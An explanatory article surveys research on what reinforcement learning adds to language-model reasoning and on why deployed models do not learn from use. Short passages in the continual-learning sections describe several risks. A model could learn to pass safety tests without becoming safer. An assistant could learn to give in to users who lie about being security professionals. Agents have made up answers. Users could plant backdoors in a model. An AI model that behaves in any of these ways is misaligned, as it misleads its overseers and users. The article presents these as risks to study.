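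RL can raise a model's average score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower it when the model gets many. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one on 30% of attempts and the harder one on 1%, and after RL the rates are 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the easier problem and has a 92% chance of solving the harder one, for an average of 96%. The RL model can't get above 50% because it never solves the harder problem. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, where RL increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it failed on every attempt.

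A base model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The programming results showed the same pattern, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

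They also found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained to imitate it, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed, which suggests it had learned solutions the base model lacked.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a very small model, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

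This isn't a hard test, because the base model already solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts. It had failed them at first only because the researchers made it choose the most probable token every time. The result shows that RL made the model more reliable on school mathematics, but it provides little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

### Can RL go further?

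A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If attempts are independent, a model with a 1.2% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 5% of the time. So "beyond the base model" in these studies means that the model didn't solve the problem within a particular number of attempts.

With that caveat, there is evidence on the other side. *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer, carefully controlled RL can extend what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this by choosing the training problems. They started from the observation that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

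In each round, they sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and they trained the smaller model on those solutions with SFT. They then ran GRPO on problems that were hard for the model, at least some of which it had a chance of solving. After three rounds with each of five small open models, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests was 9.8 points above the base models' average, whereas after ordinary RL it was 0.5 points below.

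Counting each model separately, the base models had failed 538 test problems on all 256 attempts. The training made 226 of these solvable. (It also made 38 others unsolvable, so the total fell to 350. For some models, the counts don't match the percentages in the same paper, so they are best read as approximate.)

This is weaker support for RL than the title suggests. The teacher's solutions added outside knowledge, and Cai and colleagues didn't test how much those solutions would have helped without RL. Some starting scores also look far too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt and 0% on AIME 2024, but Kang and colleagues, in the study of first answers, measured over 80% for the same model across five mathematics sets. The test probably cut off its long answers or failed to parse them. If so, some of the "newly solved" problems are ones where the model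 learned to finish before the cutoff.

The effect of ordinary RL also varies widely around its average. RL raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The base model therefore doesn't always score higher when both models get many attempts, although Qwen3-8B's low starting score raises the same doubt about the test.

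### A few decisions

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which of RL's changes matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base and RL-trained models write solutions together. The base model sampled each token as usual unless the two models disagreed on the most probable one, in which case the system used the RL model's choice.

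The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Much of the effect came from the first word. The RL model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way, with no other help, raised accuracy to 13.2%. The RL model's later token choices added another 5.2 points.

The choice of tokens mattered as well as their position. When the researchers kept "Alright" and used the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7%. Simple rules for inserting "Wait" made accuracy much worse, and one cut it to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. This fits the earlier evidence that counting words like "Wait" reveals little about what RL taught.

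The table shows the percentage of problems solved with different numbers of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| After RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base with the RL model's choices | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The first two rows are consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, since RL's advantage disappears by 256 attempts. The third row complicates that conclusion because the RL model's choices were more useful than its own pass@256 suggests. They helped most when the base model kept its variety everywhere else. The combination's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created solutions the base model could never have written.

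For small models, then, it is roughly right to say that RL only makes existing solutions more likely. But this understates the effect, because knowing which continuation to choose at a few important points is part of knowing how to solve a problem.

### How much of the gain is format?

Du and colleagues measured the effect of answer format by scoring each solution twice, once strictly and once ignoring the format. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, from a short RL run and a much longer one. The two rows for the untrained model differ slightly because they come from separate evaluations.

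| Version | Right, in the required format | Right, in any format | Required format used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained (short run) | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After the short run | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Untrained (long run) | 5.0 | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| After the long run | 40.8 | 40.8 | 98.3 |

The short training run more than tripled the model's accuracy by the strict score. When format is ignored, the gain was 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The long training run raised the strict score by 35.8 points, of which 10.8 came from reaching more right answers and the rest from presenting them properly. Continued training therefore improved the model's reasoning, but the strict score overstated that improvement more than threefold.

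The formatting gain also carried over to other problems. In another run, training on GSM8K raised the strict score on MATH-500 by 13 points, but the score that ignores formatting rose by only 3. Someone who saw only the strict score might mistake the 13-point gain for transfer of mathematical skill.

To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to recognisable kinds of text. They trained one autoencoder on the model's activity before and throughout RL to follow the same features over time. Only about ten changed much. Those that grew stronger responded to things like arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Some of those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem.

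Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity raised its strict score to 19.2%, slightly above the score from the short RL run. The same method failed for reasoning. The trained model needed another set of features for arithmetic, and removing them cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. But adding them to the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that RL had gained on that test. The model was very small, and the experiments on removing features were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion weights.

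### Why random rewards worked

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer key with increasingly useless rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| The right answer | +29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
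| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about which attempts were right, so something other than learning from mistakes must have raised the model's score.

One possible explanation is that training reinforces a habit the model already had. In 65% of its solutions, the model wrote Python code and predicted the output without running it. It was right about 61% of the time with this method, compared with about a third of the time without it. After training with rewards decided by coin tosses, it wrote code in over 95% of its solutions. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points.

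Other models behaved differently. Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code but was more accurate when it didn't, and 94% of its average gain came from problems where it stopped using code. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little from the useless rewards or got worse. The Python prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Random rewards can favour some habits over others, even though their pushes up and down ought to cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which in GRPO limits how much one step can gain from changing a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches its limit, because that would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and over many updates the model may drift towards what it already tended to write. Without clipping,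 some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, gives two rival explanations for why a model can improve under random rewards. The first is that it may have seen the test problems in training. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this overlap, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second is that a strong model may improve for some other reason. One study supports this, as it found the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains and saw gains outside the Qwen family.

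The review leaves the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's technical report acknowledged possible contamination, because the training and validation sets of MATH are so similar. The results on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, also fit this explanation. On that test, the weak and useless rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, well below the gain from rewards based on the answer key.

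If the effect depends on the prompt, contamination can't fully explain it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on strings of meaningless tokens. With OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour even when the reward carries no information, and some of the random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

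Many of the experiments on self-training with majority votes used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so part of their gains may have the same origin. A random-reward run would be a useful control for any new method. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest a control that needs less compute, which is to check that the RL model at least beats the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples. In a test by Du and colleagues, the RL model barely did so on GSM8K, scoring 76.0% without examples against the untrained model's 74.8% with them. It had a clear lead on the harder MATH-500, 61.4% against 45.2%. Format and familiarity explain a lot of the gain on easy tests, but apparently not all of it on harder ones.

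### When the attempts become too alike

RL works by making successful attempts more probable, which leaves less probability for everything else. Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If a model gives four tokens a probability of 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one token 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Entropy collapse is a steep fall in this number during training.

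In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 16 solutions from the model had 15.6 different openings on average before RL and 3.2 after. If later training includes an unfamiliar problem that calls for an approach the model no longer tries, every attempt fails and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, those in the successful attempts, and proposes adjusting how much they count in training. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it more specifically to continued training on tokens that the model already gets right with high confidence. If a model gives the next token a probability of 99%, pushing it higher teaches the model almost nothing and leaves almost no chance of choosing an alternative. When the researchers skipped such tokens in successful attempts, entropy rose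 during training instead of falling in all three models they tested.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also partly blames the order of the training problems. It proposes planning that order better and treating different tokens differently.

Simpler remedies have had mixed results. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). The same paper reports that one common kind of remedy often fails because it strengthens learning on the tokens the model is unsure about, which makes entropy change faster. Yue and colleagues tested a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, a remedy some researchers recommend. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 fell well below that of ordinary GRPO.

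Making a model's output more random doesn't necessarily bring back approaches it stopped using during RL. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL model until its entropy matched the base model's. Given many attempts at each problem, the RL model then solved slightly more problems than it had at the lower temperature, but still fewer than the base model.

The loss of variety is therefore real, but it explains only part of the narrowing. A model with fewer approaches would plausibly adapt less well to a new subject, but these experiments tested models only in the subject they were trained on.

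### Work that a program can't score

RL would cover only some tasks even if it worked perfectly on those, because some answers take too long to grade. One pass through the DAPO mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, produces about 139,000 answers, which a program can compare with the answer key using very little computation. If the answers were explanations of contracts, and a lawyer needed ten minutes to judge each one, grading a single pass would take more than eleven years of full-time work.

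The survey by Pan and colleagues describes problems with the alternatives to an automatic check. Human ratings are expensive. Ratings by another AI model are cheap, but the rater may favor its own style, and the order of the answers may affect its ratings. A learned reward model soon has to score text unlike anything it was trained on, because the language model's writing keeps changing. Even a small rewording can change the score considerably.

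Gaps in the rewards can also shape behaviour, as with the agents that made up answers after training only on solvable tasks. But RL can also improve skills that the rewards don't cover. Training on everyday chat improved performance in mathematics, and a large model that practised office work got better at software engineering.

Coverage best explains why progress is slower in work that is hard to score. It doesn't explain why training on one game can lower a model's score on another, since a program can score both games. Those losses have more to do with what the model forgets and the habits it picks up.

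### What the frontier results change

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and the largest in Yue and colleagues' comparison had only 32 billion. Much stronger systems have since solved famous open problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

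A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, with a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and states that one of its internal models found the core algorithm with no human input.

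Nobody had solved these problems before, so the systems can't have copied the solutions from their training data or from a teacher. Any limits RL has in a model with 7 billion weights are therefore not limits on what AI systems in general can discover.

But the proofs don't show how much of this ability came from RL. The systems behind them also have far larger base models and can use far more computation on each problem, and for the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician guided the approach. A proof checker helps too, because it can reject any number of failed attempts and keep the one that works. Small base models caught up with their RL versions in the same situation, where only one of many attempts has to succeed.

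Long proofs also make it hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate to 99% per step, the model will succeed on 37% of attempts. RL can therefore let a model complete proofs it almost never completed before, without teaching it any step it couldn't already do.

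Measuring RL's share would require comparing the same base model with and without RL at that scale, on the same problems and with the same tools, human guidance and computation. Even a large effect in formal mathematics might not carry over to legal advice or essay writing, because formal proofs are unusually easy to check reliably.

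## Why does a deployed model not learn from its mistakes?

A model is trained before release, and its weights then stay fixed. Even a model that can help prove a famous conjecture may therefore repeat a crash that a user reported the day before.

### From training to release

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate that fixed version for abilities and dangers, and deploy it. Users work with the same version until the developers replace it, so the test results describe the product people use.

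A user's correction lasts only while it stays in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The correction disappears when the conversation ends, or earlier if the conversation outgrows the window and the software replaces the older part with a summary.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes two cases in which a model lost what it had picked up while working with him. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions became good after he rewrote some of them. By the next session, it had lost its sense of his style. In a long programming session, a coding agent often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of their earlier work left out the reason for it.

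Developers can still update the weights to correct a deployed model's failures, but this can take months. They look for problems in how people use the model, train it further to reduce them, and test whether users prefer the new version, as *How we teach AI models* explains. This process is more likely to correct mistakes that many users encounter. For example, developers might well train the model to avoid writing code that crashes on empty lists, but they have little reason to teach it that one company records its delivery times in minutes.

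### What would the model learn from?

RL can't easily update the weights while people use the model, because it requires a score and most real tasks don't come with one. If a user asks for a summary of a contract and then closes the window, the summary may have been perfect, or the user may have given up.

Some tasks have a clear result but can't be repeated. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, whereas a model in use often gets only one. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that the difficulty of repeating tasks has slowed progress even where success is easy to check. A developer can give a thousand copies of an agent the same software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites for agents to practise on, but this takes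 a lot of work. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election to find out which decision mattered, and the result may arrive months after the decision.

A single user also provides little training data. Weight updates usually need many examples, whereas a person may need only one correction. According to Patel, this is why products that already retrain on use, such as Cursor's code-suggestion model with its 400 million requests a day, have applied the same updates for every user.

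Users may also teach the model something harmful without meaning to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. When it refuses some requests, users object that they are security professionals, and 95 out of 100 of them are telling the truth. The assistant would learn that giving in usually satisfies users, so it would also give in to the five who are lying.

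Users could also deliberately attack a model that learns from everyone. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel asks how developers would stop them from planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

### What could an update damage?

Teaching a model something correct can still damage its other abilities, because they depend on the same weights that training changes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting. In one study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights, further fine-tuning damaged knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the damage was greater in the larger models. Another study found that training on a series of new tasks also weakened instruction following and safety training. Some of the loss may be recoverable, since a third study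 found that models sometimes still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task.

Privacy is another obstacle. If a hospital's conversations changed the weights that every customer uses, details about patients might turn up in someone else's answers. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists such leaks among the risks, along with systems that become impossible to audit. Removing one lesson from a model's weights is much harder than deleting a stored document, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that nobody knows how to do it reliably.

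Giving each customer a separate copy of the weights would limit the leaks, but it would be expensive. A chip has to read weights from memory to produce a token, and one read can serve thousands of conversations if they all use the same weights. Patel cites a rough calculation that a model like DeepSeek-V3 uses its hardware fully only with more than 2,400 conversations running at once. Someone with private weights and a single conversation might need over 100 times as much computing capacity for the same work. A large company could generate enough traffic to avoid needing most of that extra capacity.

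Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer resources. It leaves the shared weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Each set needs only about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, but the method can't handle larger changes in skill.

Finally, a safety test applies only to the version tested. Suppose the coding assistant refuses to write malicious software when evaluators ask for it, then after release learns from security researchers who discuss software flaws for good reasons. Six months later, it may know much more about attacks and refuse less often, while the official report still describes the version tested. Repeating the tests wouldn't fully solve this, because a model that also learned from the test sessions might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

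The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several remedies, such as retesting a model once it differs from the tested version by a set amount, or keeping safety behaviour in a part of the model that doesn't change. It acknowledges that none is fully developed. Patel would replace the single check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. Stephanie Chan points out in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that many methods for making models behave as intended, like the tests, assume a single model that stays the same.

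### Keeping the lesson outside the weights

Developers avoid many of these problems by storing lessons as text for the model to read when needed. The table shows how four such methods could handle Monday's crash.

| Method | What happens on Tuesday | What it can keep | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long context | Monday's whole conversation is still in view | Exact wording, including the error message and the reasons for the fix | Anything beyond the limit of the window, and sometimes details within a very long text |
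| Saved notes | The software adds a short note about empty lists to the new conversation | Facts, preferences and brief lessons | Whatever the writer of the note left out |
| Retrieval | The software searches a store of past conversations and documents | Far more text than the window can hold | A lesson that the search doesn't connect with the new task |
| Edited instructions | The agent reads a file with the rule "check for an empty list before dividing" | Rules that apply to many tasks | Judgement that is hard to put into words |

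Long context preserves the most detail, but it takes a lot of memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, Patel puts this at 320 kilobytes per token. A million tokens would therefore need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights take up. Divided by the 15 trillion tokens of training data, the weights come to about 0.075 bits per token, 35 million times less than the stored results take. Training discards nearly all of the exact wording, and Patel thinks such compression helps a learner to generalise.

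Notes and instructions take up much less space, but someone has to choose what goes into them. Shalev and colleagues showed with their reflector that this skill is partly trainable, though the benefit did not reliably carry over to a different environment. The model also has to be able to follow the notes. In experiments by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, small models often failed to act on even exact feedback.

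People can read, correct and delete a written lesson, which they can't do with a change to the weights. But notes don't fully solve the problem with safety tests. Evaluators may have tested the model only without notes, and it may behave differently with six months of them.

### Is this a barrier to general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a person. Patel argued in June 2025 that models' inability to learn on the job was a main reason not to expect AGI soon. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. His human editors had probably started with less general knowledge than the models, but they noticed what worked, thought about their failures and improved over months. He thought that if AI progress stopped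 then, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

He compares relying on written notes to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying for the first time. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

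The analogy is convincing for skills that take practice, but it may exaggerate the problem for office work. The students in the analogy are all beginners, whereas a language model can already write and program. In a new job, it may mostly lack information about the company, much of which can go into notes.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a similar objection in his newsletter, Interconnects. He calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", and thinks models seem slow to adapt because hardly anyone has given them the relevant records of their work. By one model's estimate, everything he had published in the newsletter came to only about 500,000 tokens, few enough to fit into some existing context windows. He expected better tools for managing such material in 2026, and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. He doesn't think machines have to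 learn as people do.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that broad training and learning within the context window might be enough for AI at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure. He added that users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain about its lack of experience at their company. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that programming is a special case because the code itself is a written record of the work, which other jobs may lack. Amodei replied that this was an example of a model getting everything it needed from its context, since it can read code that a new programmer may take six months to understand.

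In April, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he was "a little bit confused" by the excitement about continual learning as a separate goal. He thinks OpenAI is already building it. In *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he explains that the GPT models attracted interest because they could learn from examples in their context, and that OpenAI uses RL to improve this ability. So the two sides disagree partly about what the term means. Pachocki includes learning that doesn't change the weights, and so do Hou, Zhang and colleagues in their survey, as long as the system keeps what it learned.

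The practical disagreement is about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge can be written down, and whether a model can use it all at once. The case for notes and memory is weakest where it relies on long contexts. Amodei acknowledged that models can do worse on texts longer than those they trained on, but called this an engineering problem. Patel's example of a video editor is hard for text-based memory because an hour of video takes up around a million tokens. Six months of the editor's experience would not fit in a context window that size, although written notes about the edits might.

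A third group expects methods that change the weights to work soon. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" major papers away. Amodei, who partly belongs to this group, doubted that continual learning was necessary for most of what he expects from AI, but saw a good chance of solving it within one to two years. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so he has a stake in the answer, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in the success of the models they already sell.

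Much of the optimism rests on new designs from Google. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Transformer also reports doubts about these designs. The models built with Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, and its lead author doubted that the method was enough alone. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still have to prepare the training data, whereas a person at work has to recognise what there is to learn.

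Patel became more hopeful about self-distillation. In his scenario for late 2027, a model works with a user for a week, and the user gives the result a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, self-distillation could move what the model learned that week into its weights. The method needs no answer key, and Patel expects it to change only what the lesson requires.

In tests on small models by Adhinarta and colleagues, self-distillation with SDPO improved a model on the programming problems it practised but not on new ones, and training on chemistry made it worse in other areas. A user who gave a thumbs up to a whole week of the model's work would also be approving any mistakes they hadn't noticed.

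As of August 2026, Patel was still writing about continual learning as a future development. He and Amodei have both estimated when AI will pass nearly the same test, which is for an AI video editor to understand a client's preferences as well as a human editor would after six months. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn this well on the job in any white-collar work by 2032. In February 2026, Amodei guessed, also at roughly even odds, that the video editor was one to three years away. If an AI editor passes with good notes and fixed weights, that will be evidence against Patel's view that such learning requires changing the weights.

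## What happens when a model's weights are updated after deployment?

Updating a deployed model's weights can damage its existing abilities or teach it the wrong lesson. Researchers have measured both risks, mostly on small open models. At least one company already retrains a model on user interactions several times a day.

### Why RL usually forgets less than SFT

Catastrophic forgetting depends partly on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. They trained dozens of versions with SFT and with GRPO to compare versions that had learned the new task equally well. The older abilities stayed almost intact as the new skill improved with GRPO, but declined with SFT, most steeply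 after mathematics training, where even a small gain came with a large loss.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many solutions, and RL tends towards the one nearest to the current model. Suppose a model sees a handwritten 4 and has to name any even digit. Both 4 and 8 count as right, and 9 is wrong. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, for the starting model and for three policies that solve the task perfectly. The last column gives the KL divergence from the starting model, Σ π × log₂(π / π₀), where π is the new probability of each answer and π₀ the old one.

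| Policy | "4" | "8" | "9" | Distance from the start (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Keeps the balance between right answers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always answers 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Always answers 8 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3.3 |

SFT moves the model towards the answers in its training examples. If every example has the answer 8, the model has to learn to always give an answer it rarely gave before. In on-policy training, the model generates its own answers, and four out of five of its right answers are 4. Training on only the right answers leads to the 80–20 policy, which is the closest to the original model of all the policies that are always right. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward also reaches the closest such policy.

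GRPO also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. Two experiments tested which difference affected forgetting. A model trained only on its own right answers forgot as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on right and wrong answers written by others forgot about as much as one trained with SFT.

The KL divergence on the new task alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58% in the image network. When the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the image network's existing answers and used those for SFT, the network forgot even less than with RL, so limiting forgetting doesn't require RL.

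KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, and the proof uses the opposite order from the one that best predicted forgetting. The proof's order still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the image network, so the mismatch may not matter much.

### Losses that an average can hide

RL may find the solution closest to the original model, but that solution can still be far from it. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image network similar to the one in *RL's Razor* to recognise clothes, then used GRPO to teach it to tell odd digits from even ones. Its accuracy on clothes fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. It probably had to change much more because it had seen only clothes before RL, whereas the network in *RL's Razor* had trained on both clothes and digits.

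They found the same problem in Qwen3-VL, a family of small open models that handle both images and text. After RL on a single subject, scores on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell by up to 67% of their starting value. Science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs, so the average over all benchmarks hardly moved. For example, if one of ten benchmarks falls by 60% and the other nine rise by 5%, the average falls by only 1.5%. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the average change over the k worst benchmarks, starting with k = 1.

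Four text-only models forgot little in the same study, which agrees with *RL's Razor*. But text models can forget too. The Llama agents in the experiments by Liu and colleagues lost skill in some environments after RL in others.

The proposed remedy protects a model's existing abilities without needing examples of them. Before RL, the researchers recorded the model's predictions on strings of random tokens, and during RL they penalised the model for deviating from those predictions. Across three subjects and three model sizes, this kept the largest benchmark drop between 0.1% and 9.1%. With every other method they compared, performance fell by at least 36% on some benchmark.

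### Eight methods on a stream of tasks

Forgetting is only half of continual learning, because a model that never changes forgets nothing. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a paper from July, compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B by what they gain as well as what they lose:

- GEPA rewrites the model's instructions after reviewing its attempts, and ACE maintains a playbook of notes. Neither changes the weights.
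- SFT trains on example answers. SDFT, a form of self-distillation, uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which limits how far each stage can move it.
- GRPO is the usual RL algorithm. The method labelled SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse attempts, so it differs from the token-by-token SDPO of Hübotter and colleagues.
- Cartridges trains a compact memory that the frozen model reads before each question. In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

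The researchers trained on one task after another and tested every task after each stage. The results form a forgetting matrix, in which R[i, j] is the accuracy on task j after stage i, and row 0 is the untrained model. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| After stage 1 | 60 | 22 | 61 |
| After stage 2 | 57 | 60 | 63 |
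| After stage 3 | 55 | 25 | 70 |

Backward transfer measures how later training changed the score on tasks the model had already learned. With K tasks, it is

BWT = Σ (R[K, k] − R[k, k]) / (K − 1), for k = 1 to K − 1

In the example, task 1 fell from 60 to 55 and task 2 from 60 to 25, so BWT = (−5 − 35) / 2 = −20. Forward transfer measures how earlier training changed the score on tasks still to come:

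FWT = Σ (R[k−1, k] − R[0, k]) / (K − 1), for k = 2 to K

Task 2 had risen from 20 to 22 before its own training began, and task 3 from 60 to 63, so FWT = (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5. Neither number includes the gain on a task during its own training stage. A method that leaves the model unchanged scores zero on both.

The real sequence was tool use, then financial calculations, then biology, with 500 training examples per task. GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance during the finance stage and lost nearly all of them during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. Scores for Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or declined.

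GEPA's collapse is less serious than it looks because the model's weights never changed. A deployed system could save the finance instructions and reload them for finance questions, which the test didn't allow. Each task also required its own answer format, and a wrong format scored zero, so some of the loss may have come from instructions written for the biology answer format.

The methods ranked differently when the model had to replace outdated knowledge. The training data covered facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and the tests also included facts that had stayed the same. GRPO did best among the methods that change the weights, with an average gain of 1.6 points over the untrained model and a peak gain of 6.2. GEPA learned more of the changed facts but got worse on the unchanged ones. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15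 on a scale from 0 to 1.

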